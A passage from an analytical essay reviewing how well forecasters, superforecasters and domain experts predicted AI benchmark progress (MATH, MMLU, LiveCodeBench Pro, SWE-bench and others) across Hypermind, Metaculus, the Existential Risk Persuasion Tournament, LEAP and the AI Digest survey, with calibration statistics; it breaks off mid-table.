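The group estimated future MATH scores in several ways. Scores had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in a little under 16 months, or about 2.9 points a month by Steinhardt's arithmetic, and another year at that rate would give 85%. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early gain, Steinhardt assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also estimated the effect of improvements that researchers could still make, such as better ways of choosing among a model's many attempted answers, and got a median of 71% from that too. He put a 12% chance on nobody making significant progress.

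He then moved his numbers up slightly, towards the Metaculus community's, and settled on this forecast:

| Percentile | MATH score, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| 10th | 55% |
| 33rd | 66% |
| 50th | 73% |
| 80th | 84% |
| 90th | 90% |

For MMLU, he noticed that two existing models were good at different things. Chinchilla had the best overall score, 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. A model that combined their strengths would gain

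*(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points*

and reach 74.2% without any new ideas. Adding further improvements and the general trend, Steinhardt chose a median of 82%, with a 25th percentile of 77% and a 75th of 89%.

The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. Metaculus forecasters had predicted similar but slightly faster progress on the same date. Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done a little better than he had, because his error was larger on MMLU than on MATH.

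Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August 2022, about four weeks longer than Steinhardt, and could have read his reasoning. When he wrote it, their medians were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. Their MATH distribution was narrow and included the result, and Steinhardt rated their forecast above his own. On MMLU, the result was again far above their whole distribution. Steinhardt had said beforehand that 72.5% looked too low, because he expected a higher score from just combining Chinchilla and Minerva.

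This second MMLU miss points to a real fault in Hypermind's combined forecasts. The forecasters already knew the 2022 result, and a calibrated forecaster who has seen one miss is no more likely than usual to miss again the next year. For a benchmark picked in advance, the chance of upper tail misses two years running is therefore 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. The chance of this happening on at least one of the contest's four benchmarks is about 1%, if the benchmarks are independent.

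A participant asked whether the 2023 figures included forecasts that people had made in 2021 and never updated. If many were that old, the second miss would partly repeat the first. The same participant thought that Hypermind's traders were less well informed than those elsewhere, and that showing them the current score may have pulled their forecasts down.

The MATH result also depended on a ruling about training data. The official score came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on written-out solutions. The same paper had a method of choosing among answers that scored about 10 points higher, but its training used data the contest didn't allow. The exclusion may help explain why the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed with a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, both above the official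 result. Steinhardt had the final say in ambiguous cases while also competing, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". The ruling made little difference to his own record, because a score of about 80% would have been near the 68th percentile of his forecast.

He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. By his rough estimate, 11 points of the improvement on MATH came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and another 8 from the fine-tuning on written-out solutions. He had listed most of the important factors but forgot that newer models would train on more data and that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some respects. He rated his reasoning as good but not great, and cautioned that he had only two results to judge from.

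### How the 2024 and 2025 questions ended

Steinhardt had forecast the MATH result for June 2024 with a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a result above 97.5% at about 7%, close to the 5% implied by his forecast.

The 2024 MATH result stayed below the top of Steinhardt's 90% interval. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score by the start of 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. Since the best score can only rise, it was at most 94.8% six months earlier, assuming the same eligibility rules for systems. In early 2025, Metaculus displayed 91.1 next to its yearly MATH questions without labeling it as a result or a forecast. If 91.1 was the 2024 result, it was above Steinhardt's median but well inside his 90% interval.

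The assumption about the rules matters because people disagreed over them. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH. A researcher who had helped collect the benchmark's human scores argued that this shouldn't count, because a program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer. Another reader pointed out that the text of the Metaculus question didn't rule it out.

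Metaculus closed its last yearly questions on both benchmarks on 29 June 2025. Months later, the MATH question and Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) were both still unresolved. For MATH, the earlier 94.8% is at least a minimum for the outcome. The table compares the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 with what is known.

| Date | Hypermind median, 2021 | Medians from July 2022 | Result on MATH |
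|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | none | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | Hypermind 64.1%, Steinhardt 73%, Metaculus 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | Steinhardt 80.7%, Metaculus 83% | between 69.6% and 94.8% |
| June 2025 | 52% | Metaculus 88% | at least 94.8% |

The 2021 forecast for 2025, which had seemed bold to Steinhardt, was too low by at least 43 points. Its range was roughly 40% to 60%, though limits in Hypermind's software may have made that range too narrow. Once Minerva had reached 50.3%, the 2021 forecasts for the next two years were certain to be too low and the forecast for 2025 was almost certain to be, so the four years of MATH forecasts should not be counted as four separate failures.

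The Metaculus median for 2025 was also too low, by at least 7 points. By the time the question closed, the median was 97.2%, with half of the probability between 94.7% and 98.8%. Forecasts made that late deserve little credit. On Barnett's question, for example, the final median of 95% almost exactly matched the result, but OpenAI had already reported about 95% for its o1 model the previous September.

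### An unforeseen jump or unprepared forecasters

One reading of the contest is that the forecasters failed to foresee a jump. The best published score on MATH had barely moved for more than a year before Minerva raised it by 43 points. Lifland and Samotsvety hadn't expected that either. On this view, the forecasts did better in the second year because the score rose by only 19 points and everyone making new forecasts already knew about Minerva.

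The other explanation is that the first forecasters were poorly equipped and that people improved with practice. The prizes were small, the software restricted wide distributions, and many participants may have known little about AI. Some evidence for a lack of practice comes from outside the contest. Lifland, who ranked near the top of Metaculus, reviewed his forecasts there and found that the results of numerical questions fell too often among the values he had considered least likely, even though the site's software allows much wider distributions than the contest's did. His yes-or-no forecasts didn't have this problem.

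The first reading fits MATH better, because good forecasters with suitable tools also failed to predict the result. The second fits MMLU, where progress was steadier and the software may have turned an ordinary error into a tail miss. Hypermind's forecasters also erred again a year later, in a way Steinhardt had spotted in advance.

There is little evidence that practice helped. Steinhardt hadn't registered a numerical forecast in 2021, and he didn't evaluate any Metaculus forecasts for June 2022, so neither has a first-round score for comparison. Only Hypermind has results in both years on the same benchmarks, and it improved on MATH but not on MMLU. Steinhardt's second review also left out Something Something v2 and adversarial CIFAR-10, the two benchmarks on which Hypermind had done acceptably the first time. Separating the effect of practice from that of an easier year would require following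 the same individual forecasters through several rounds, including at least one with a jump as large as Minerva's.

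## The record of expert and superforecaster panels

Many of Hypermind's forecasters may have known little about AI, so a better-chosen panel might have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts. Most of their AI forecasts that have resolved were too low, but few of the outcomes fell in the tails of the forecasts.

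### How the tournament worked

Participants went through four stages over four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could not update their forecasts after 31 October 2022, so their record is easier to judge than one from an open platform such as Metaculus, where forecasters can adjust as the outcome becomes clearer.

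By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The total of 172 probably counts each date and part of a question separately, since one participant recalled debating 59 questions, and the MATH benchmark alone had forecasts for both 2024 and 2030. So the 38 resolved questions probably cover fewer than 38 subjects.

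### Four results on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute singles out four AI results. Three are the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave each result. The last two columns convert these probabilities into outcome percentiles, assuming that each is the probability of a result at least as good as the one that occurred.

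| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome percentile, superforecasters | Outcome percentile, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 90.7 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 92.8 | 75 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 79.9 | 56.5 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 97.7 | 91.4 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | | |

On this reading, the superforecasters' forecast for the Olympiad gold is the only tail miss among the eight forecasts. Their MATH and MMLU forecasts were nearly misses too. The experts' forecasts were too low on all four questions, but none of the results should have astonished them.

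The institute's summary describes the figures only as probabilities assigned "to the achieved outcomes." The meaning is fairly clear for the Olympiad, because forecasters gave a distribution over years, and 2.3% is presumably the probability that superforecasters put on 2025 or earlier. It is less clear for benchmark scores, since the probability of any exact score is close to zero. The table assumes that the figures are probabilities of a score at least as high as the result, but this needs checking. If they are instead probabilities of some range around the result, the percentiles can't be calculated from them.

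The experts' forecasts for MATH in 2024 allow a rough check, with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. If their distribution was a bell curve, a result with a 21.4% chance of being exceeded would be about 87%. Such a score is possible, because the best score was already 69.6% in June 2023 and Barnett's Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025.

If the tournament instead used a result near 94.8%, the experts should have given only about a 5% chance of anything higher. The 21.4% could then be an average across experts, some of whom thought scores that high were much more likely than the median expert did. MATH would then be a borderline miss in the upper tail for the median expert but an unremarkable result for the pooled group. The assumption is plausible, but the published percentiles don't show whether it is correct.

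### How strong the evidence is

Counting tail misses ignores the fact that several of the superforecasters' outcomes landed just short of the 95th percentile. Fisher's method takes this into account by combining the upper-tail probabilities. For the superforecasters, the statistic is

*X = −2 (ln 0.093 + ln 0.072 + ln 0.201 + ln 0.023) = 20.8*

If the four questions are independent, a calibrated group would get a statistic at least as high as the superforecasters' about 0.8% of the time. It would match or exceed the experts' statistic of 12.4 about 13% of the time. Taken at face value, these results show that the superforecasters forecast too low, while the experts may have been unlucky.

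But the four questions weren't independent. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and the systems that reached gold at the Olympiad also benefited from progress in language models. Anyone who underestimated that progress in 2022 was likely to forecast too low on all four.

Another problem with the Olympiad question is that it had no fixed resolution date and resolved by mid-2025 only because AI systems reached gold early. A fair test would include the tournament's other questions about dates, such as when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear.

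The next table shows how much these two problems matter. It uses a standard correction to Fisher's method for correlated questions, with a correlation of 0.3 on the bell curve, as in the earlier four-question example.

| Chance that a calibrated group would do at least as badly | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| All four results, independent | 0.8% | 13% |
| All four results, correlation of 0.3 | 3% | 17% |
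| Without the Olympiad, independent | 4% | 28% |
| Without the Olympiad, correlation of 0.3 | 7% | 29% |

Assuming a correlation of 0.3 weakens the evidence that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated from strong to suggestive. The true correlation may well be higher, since all three are tests of language models, and that would weaken the evidence further.

The 38 resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress besides the four results the institute chose, and adding them could strengthen or weaken the case. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* mentions that the price of computing had already moved outside the tournament's 90% interval and that the forecast for the cost of a training run in 2024 was already inaccurate.

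The gap between the two groups is easier to interpret than either group's calibration, since both forecast the same outcomes. Experts gave a higher probability to all four results. On the Olympiad, they thought gold by 2025 was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. How much better this makes the experts look depends on the scoring rule. The Brier penalty is 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, both close to the maximum of 1. The log penalties are 2.5 and 3.8, a much larger difference.

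### What the July forecasts would have shown

The superforecasters' MATH record would look much worse if the tournament had ended after its first stage. Their initial forecasts for 2024, most made around July 2022, had a 95th percentile of 55%. The best score reached 69.6% in June 2023, so the outcome was certain to exceed that percentile a year before the question was due.

Google published Minerva's result just as people were submitting those first forecasts. Many superforecasters apparently hadn't heard of it or didn't have time to account for it. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, though the experts may simply have learned of Minerva sooner.

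By October, at least some participants had read about the Hypermind results. One cited the actual 50.3% against the predicted 12.7% and wrote that they took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". Participants had just seen Minerva's jump when they made their final forecasts, and some knew how badly other forecasters had underestimated it, so those forecasts aren't a fresh test of whether people can foresee such a jump.

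### Steinhardt's estimate a year early

Steinhardt's 25% estimate for the superforecasters' MATH forecast was one of four he made in August 2023, using Metaculus forecasts that drew on nearly a year of extra information.

| Chance of passing the group's 95th percentile | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

If both groups were calibrated, each figure would average about 5%. Steinhardt concluded that the experts had done better, despite their narrower distributions, and that both groups had set their 95th percentiles too low.

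If the institute's figures describe the upper tail, neither result passed either group's 95th percentile. That doesn't make the estimates wrong, because if MATH and MMLU were independent, the superforecasters had about a 38% chance of no miss on either benchmark (0.75 × 0.50), and the experts about 60%. Steinhardt's ranking of the two groups held up, since the results surprised the experts less on both benchmarks.

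His method is useful for forecasts that aren't due yet, but it treats a later forecast as the outcome. Metaculus forecasters could have overreacted to GPT-4 in 2023, just as others had underreacted to language models in 2021. An analyst who had counted MMLU as half a miss for the superforecasters would have had to reverse that judgment a year later.

### Climate technology went the other way

Forecasters who underestimate AI might underestimate technology in general. The tournament suggests otherwise, because the same two groups expected too much from climate technology.

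| Result for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only medians for these questions, so the outcomes could fall at any percentile below the 50th. Still, outcomes that far below the medians would be surprising unless the forecast distributions were very wide.

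The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This brought them closer to the truth on AI and took them further from it on climate. An analyst who looked only at AI might conclude that specialists understand their subject better. The climate questions raise another possibility, which is that specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, and that AI happened to be a field where optimism paid off. (The AI and climate experts were presumably different people, so this is a comparison of types of forecaster rather than of individuals.)

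### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant differences between the groups. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile.

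The two groups could perform about equally overall while the experts led on AI because AI made up only part of the question set. When choosing whom to ask about next year's benchmarks, the AI results deserve more weight than the overall average, which includes topics such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture. But four related AI results are weak evidence for ranking the two groups.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. For example, someone who knows nothing about nuclear strategy can predict that there will be no nuclear attack next year and usually be right.

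The no-change rule would have failed on AI, since the best MATH score rose by 19 points within eight months of the tournament's close. The overall result therefore doesn't show that the rule would have beaten the participants on AI benchmarks. Extending a trend is more promising for these benchmarks, but the prediction depends on which scores the trend includes. After Minerva's jump on MATH, a short trend, a long one and one that excluded Minerva all gave different predictions.

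Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of performance to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median forecast removes errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that most people share. So although combining forecasts greatly improves accuracy overall, it doesn't protect against everyone underestimating AI progress.

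### Neither side persuaded the other

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run risks, especially those from AI. The tournament's organisers had hoped four months of discussion would narrow the disagreement, but neither group changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

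One participant thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly. The organisers asked people to work on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to cover more, so the most important disagreements about AI got little time. The participant also reported that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and found no way to get them to examine that progress more closely.

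Discussion changed some forecasts. On a question about AI computing in 2030, the experts started far above the superforecasters and then lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. A later reader of the report thought that even the experts' initial forecasts were too low. The question hasn't resolved yet, but if that reader is right, discussion made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

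The organisers also wanted to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they planned from the start to compare accuracy on early questions with accuracy on questions for 2030 and 2050. So far, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 have all been close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of how dangerous the century will be.

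Correlations near zero could mean that the two abilities are unrelated, or that 38 questions, many about rare events or slow trends, are a noisy measure of skill. If luck explains most of the differences in participants' scores, those scores won't correlate strongly with anything. Either way, neither the pessimists nor the optimists can cite their short-run results as a reason to believe them.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have another severe miss, but otherwise the result will hardly distinguish the groups, since both thought an affirmation unlikely.

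### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament collected one set of final forecasts shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The institute puts new questions to its newer panel, LEAP, every month and plans to continue through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

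Its best-known result so far concerns the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on them, far above the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026. In the same survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, so GPT-5.2 reached it about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

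According to a reader's comment on the results, the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had together solved three of the 15 problems. GPT-5.2 added only two more, so the set of problems AI systems could solve grew less than the jump in the top score suggests.

The outcome is above the median expert's 50th percentile, but the published medians don't show which percentile it reached. It was a tail miss for an expert with a median of 14% and a 95th percentile of 25%, but not for one with the same median and a 95th percentile of 45%. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

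The ranges on charts from LEAP's first surveys run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the experts' median forecasts. They measure disagreement between experts, so they don't help in judging each expert's calibration. An outcome above the 90th percentile on such a chart could still lie well inside most experts' own 90% intervals.

For some questions, the published results do include a typical forecaster's uncertainty, and these will be easier to score:

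| Question | Published forecast |
|---|---|
| Value per employee of the leading AI companies in 2026 | Median expert: 25% chance of $13 million or less, 25% chance of $21 million or more |
| Date when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees first report valuations of at least $10 billion each | Median forecaster in all three groups: 5% chance by the end of 2027; median expert: 50% chance by the end of 2032 |

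For the first question, the 50% interval runs from $13 million to $21 million, compared with a starting value of $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. For the second, the median forecaster's 5th percentile is the end of 2027, so if three such companies exist before then, the outcome will have come earlier than the 5th percentile. Neither question measures AI capabilities directly, since company valuations also depend on investors.

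The tournament found a gap between experts and superforecasters, but in LEAP the two groups forecast similar amounts of progress on most questions. Where they differ, the experts usually expect more. Forecasts seem to depend little on an expert's profession. Of 408 comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The disagreement about AI is mostly within these professions, so choosing a panel of economists over one of computer scientists shouldn't change the median forecasts much.

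The institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and then examine their views on other subjects. Because the same people answer many rounds, LEAP could eventually separate practice from luck, which the Hypermind contest couldn't do. Given the tournament's near-zero correlations, the best benchmark forecasters may not be the best at forecasting the long run.

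### A virology threshold that came early

People sometimes use benchmark forecasts to estimate when a danger will arrive. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. They estimated that AI systems with certain abilities would make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. One of those abilities was reaching a threshold score on a virology test. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to reach it before 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025, according to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute.

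An expert's median can be about five years too late without the outcome falling outside her 90% interval. Suppose her median was five years away, and she thought the threshold equally likely to be reached in any month, provided it hadn't been reached already. She would have given it about a 7% chance of being reached within six months and about a 3% chance within three. An outcome at six months would therefore be inside her 90% interval, while an outcome at three months would be outside it.

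The threshold also has the same selection problem as the Olympiad question. The 46 experts' shared error is only one observation of how well biosecurity experts forecast AI.

For anyone using the study, the date the capability arrived matters more than whether the outcome was a tail miss. The experts estimated that risk would be higher once AI had a capability that most of them expected in the 2030s. If their estimate is right, the higher risk applied from early 2025, and a government that had planned its safeguards around the median date would have started about five years late.

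## The record on larger sets of questions

The Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament have each resolved only a few AI questions, most of them about benchmarks. Metaculus has resolved many more, on subjects including computing hardware, research papers and company finances. Forecasters there were often overconfident, but they expected too much progress at least as often as too little.

### The 2019 tournament on Metaculus

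In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with prize money for good forecasts. The questions covered events between six months and more than six years ahead, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The review that Open Philanthropy published used the "Metaculus prediction", the site's weighted aggregate, as it stood when each question closed, which for many questions was more than a year before they resolved.

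The reviewer reversed some of the percentiles so that a high percentile always meant faster progress. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on all 69 showed no sign of bias, but the four types of question looked different when he separated them.

| Type of question | Example | Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | best scores on tests of text and image systems | too low |
| Computing | total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers | too high |
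| Publications | number of new papers in a subfield by a given date | too high |
| Economics | market value of technology companies | slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The contrast between benchmarks and the other types is probably not due to chance. In a regression, all three differences had p-values below 0.01, although the confidence intervals for benchmarks and economics overlapped slightly.

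A pooled test can miss this. Suppose 35 of the 69 forecasts were one standard deviation too low and the other 34 were one standard deviation too high, all with the right width. The table shows the expected long-run results.

| | 35 forecasts too low | 34 forecasts too high | All 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome percentile | 76 | 24 | 50 |
| Largest gap from an even spread | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
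| Gap needed to reject calibration | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Outcomes outside the 90% intervals | 26% | 26% | 26% |

Each group would normally fail the test by a wide margin, while the pool would usually pass. Counting hits would reveal a problem, since about 18 of the 69 outcomes would land outside the 90% intervals instead of the expected 7. The forecasters would need to raise half of their forecasts and lower the rest. But the misses would be split equally above and below the intervals, so an analyst who never separated the groups would diagnose overconfidence and advise wider distributions.

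The real tournament shows signs of too many outcomes far below the forecasts. When a forecast was too optimistic, meaning the outcome fell below its median, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If that holds for all 69 questions, between 13 and 18 outcomes fell below the 10th percentile. This range follows from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which a forecaster passes at the 5% level only if at least 24 outcomes fall below her medians and no more than 18 fall below her 10th percentiles. More than half of 24 is at least 13. A calibrated forecaster would expect about 7 outcomes below the 10th percentile, and would see 13 or more only 2% of the time if the questions were independent.

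The questions weren't independent, however. The biggest misses on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which the reviewer attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Several questions may therefore reflect the same surprise. Some questions also had little to do with AI. The top supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and a few have no graphics chips. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

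The evidence on benchmarks is stronger. The reviewer was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on them, though he thought forecasters might since have learned to expect more. He also found that none of the biggest misses was a close call like MATH, where a paper appeared on the day the question resolved.

### How much the tournament forecasters knew

The tournament's average log score was 0.701. On this version of the score, higher is better and a flat distribution over the question's range gets zero. The logarithm is in base 2, so the aggregate typically gave the actual outcome about 1.6 times the density that a flat distribution would have. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times the flat distribution's density. The reviewer concluded that the tournament forecasts beat chance only narrowly.

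About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, which may be better than it sounds. A Metaculus employee replied with the example of someone who forecasts the sum of two fair dice and gives every total its exact probability. Even this perfect forecast beats a flat distribution only two times in three, because the flat distribution does better when the total is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12. The comparison with the site's average is also a little unfair, since most Metaculus questions close much nearer to the outcome.

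Scores were about the same whether a question resolved soon after closing or much later, and they didn't improve with more forecasters. But every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and the gain from adding more may already be small at 25.

Forecasters scored better in a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020. This group, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. Open Philanthropy's reviewer found no bias on these or on the 23 yes-or-no questions, where the forecasters may have been too cautious. Because the two sets had different questions, we can't tell whether the better scores came from better forecasters or easier subjects.

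### Dillon's numerical and yes-or-no questions

Charles Dillon's 2021 study, which found no sign that the Metaculus community expected milestones too late, also covered questions with numerical answers. Of the sixteen that had resolved and had clear implications for the pace of AI, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, so these forecasts showed no overall bias.

Only 2 of the 16 outcomes fell between the forecasts' 25th and 75th percentiles, where a calibrated forecaster would expect 8. If the questions are independent, the chance of 2 or fewer is about 0.2%. If they were correlated enough to count as only 8 independent questions, with one outcome inside the range, the chance of a result that low would still be only 3.5%. These narrow ranges are one of the clearest signs of overconfidence in the AI forecasting record, but they don't show that the forecasts were generally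 too high or too low.

Both outcomes inside the interval were counts of research papers, which Dillon thought were easier to forecast because one can extend the trend. He contrasted them with a question about how many machines would reach a certain speed on a supercomputing test. A forecaster answering that question has to predict both the hardware and whether people will keep submitting results.

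Dillon also examined 41 yes-or-no questions on whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's median probabilities added up to 17.5 expected developments, but only 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a calibrated community would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. But using the 25th percentile of the individual forecasts instead of the median lowers the expected number to 13.7 and raises the chance of 11 or fewer to 25%.

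Half of these questions covered no more than 77 days. Forecasters may overestimate what will happen within two or three months and still underestimate what will happen in three years. Some developments also failed to count for procedural reasons. In one case, somebody had met the technical requirement but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required.

The community's Brier score didn't reveal the excess of predicted developments. It was 0.2027, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities would expect 0.2032. The two can agree even when forecasts are biased. For a probability *p* and a result *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the difference between the actual penalty and the one a calibrated forecaster expects is

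*(p − o)² − p(1 − p) = (o − p)(1 − 2p)*

When *p* is close to 50%, the last bracket is close to zero, so the result barely affects the comparison. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whether all of the events happen or none do. The community's average probability was about 43%, so a bias of this kind could have been large.

### Is a Brier score of 0.207 near chance?

In March 2023, one analyst calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for the Metaculus community's forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions and described this as near chance. Metaculus replied that he had used only a small part of the site's AI questions. Its researchers analyzed all 152 that had resolved, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical.

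| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (50%, or a flat distribution) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The researchers argued that 0.207 is far better than chance. Random probabilities would average 0.33, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average worse than 0.207 on events whose probability is between about 29% and 71%. A mediocre score can therefore mean that the questions were hard. The researchers also grouped the forecasts by probability and calculated a 50% interval for the share of events that happened in each group. About half of the intervals included the stated probability, as expected from a calibrated community.

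The score is compatible with good calibration, but calling it far from chance slightly overstates the evidence. With 64 questions, luck alone typically moves an average Brier score by about 0.025, even if the questions are independent. The community beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.043, less than twice that amount. This is decent evidence that the forecasters knew something, and the Metaculus prediction's lead of 0.068 is better evidence.

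A constant 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. Only 27% of the developments in Dillon's set happened, and answering 27% to every question would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.2027. Nobody knew the 27% rate in advance, but a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual questions, only that most proposed AI developments don't happen on time, could have matched the community.

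On the numerical questions, the community's penalty was 44% lower than a flat distribution's. The researchers resampled the questions many times and found less than a 0.1% chance that luck explained the lead. But a flat distribution doesn't use even the current value of the quantity being forecast, so beating it shows only modest knowledge. The scores also averaged each forecast over the whole period the question was open, which gives credit for updates made near the end.

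The three Metaculus studies shouldn't count as separate confirmations, because their questions overlap. The 152 questions include a series called "Forecasting AI Progress", which appears to be the tournament. The 2023 analysis didn't test for bias, and its authors referred readers to Dillon's work for that.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asked everyone the same questions about a single year. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, and kept 421 after filtering the data (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

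The people who volunteered weren't typical of AI experts or of the public. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Progress should therefore have exceeded their forecasts comparatively rarely.

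Their median forecasts on benchmarks were mostly close. The last column shows the actual gain as a share of the gain the median respondent expected.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
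| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied and 1 matches a strong human solution, so scores can exceed 1. Some respondents forecast an average score above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is about the highest possible, so they probably hadn't checked the limits of the scale.

Forecasters didn't all see the same starting scores. About two-thirds of those on the final leaderboard answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the organisers raised some of the starting scores in the survey to reflect o3's reported results. For SWE-bench Verified, the new starting score was 71.7%. From that score, the median respondent expected a rise of 16 points, and the actual rise was 9. Binksmith and colleagues later decided not to count the 71.7% score, because o3 had been allowed five attempts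 at each problem.

Within weeks, o3's reported score on FrontierMath exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025.

The organisers gave respondents a starting figure of 35% for Cybench, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If the median respondent had added the same 27 points to 45%, the forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been 10 points instead of 20. Many respondents also thought that AI companies would avoid publicising high scores on a hacking test. The result was 32 out of only 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up, so each task was worth about 2.6 points.

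### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be without safeguards. The company rated four risks on a scale from low to critical.

| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
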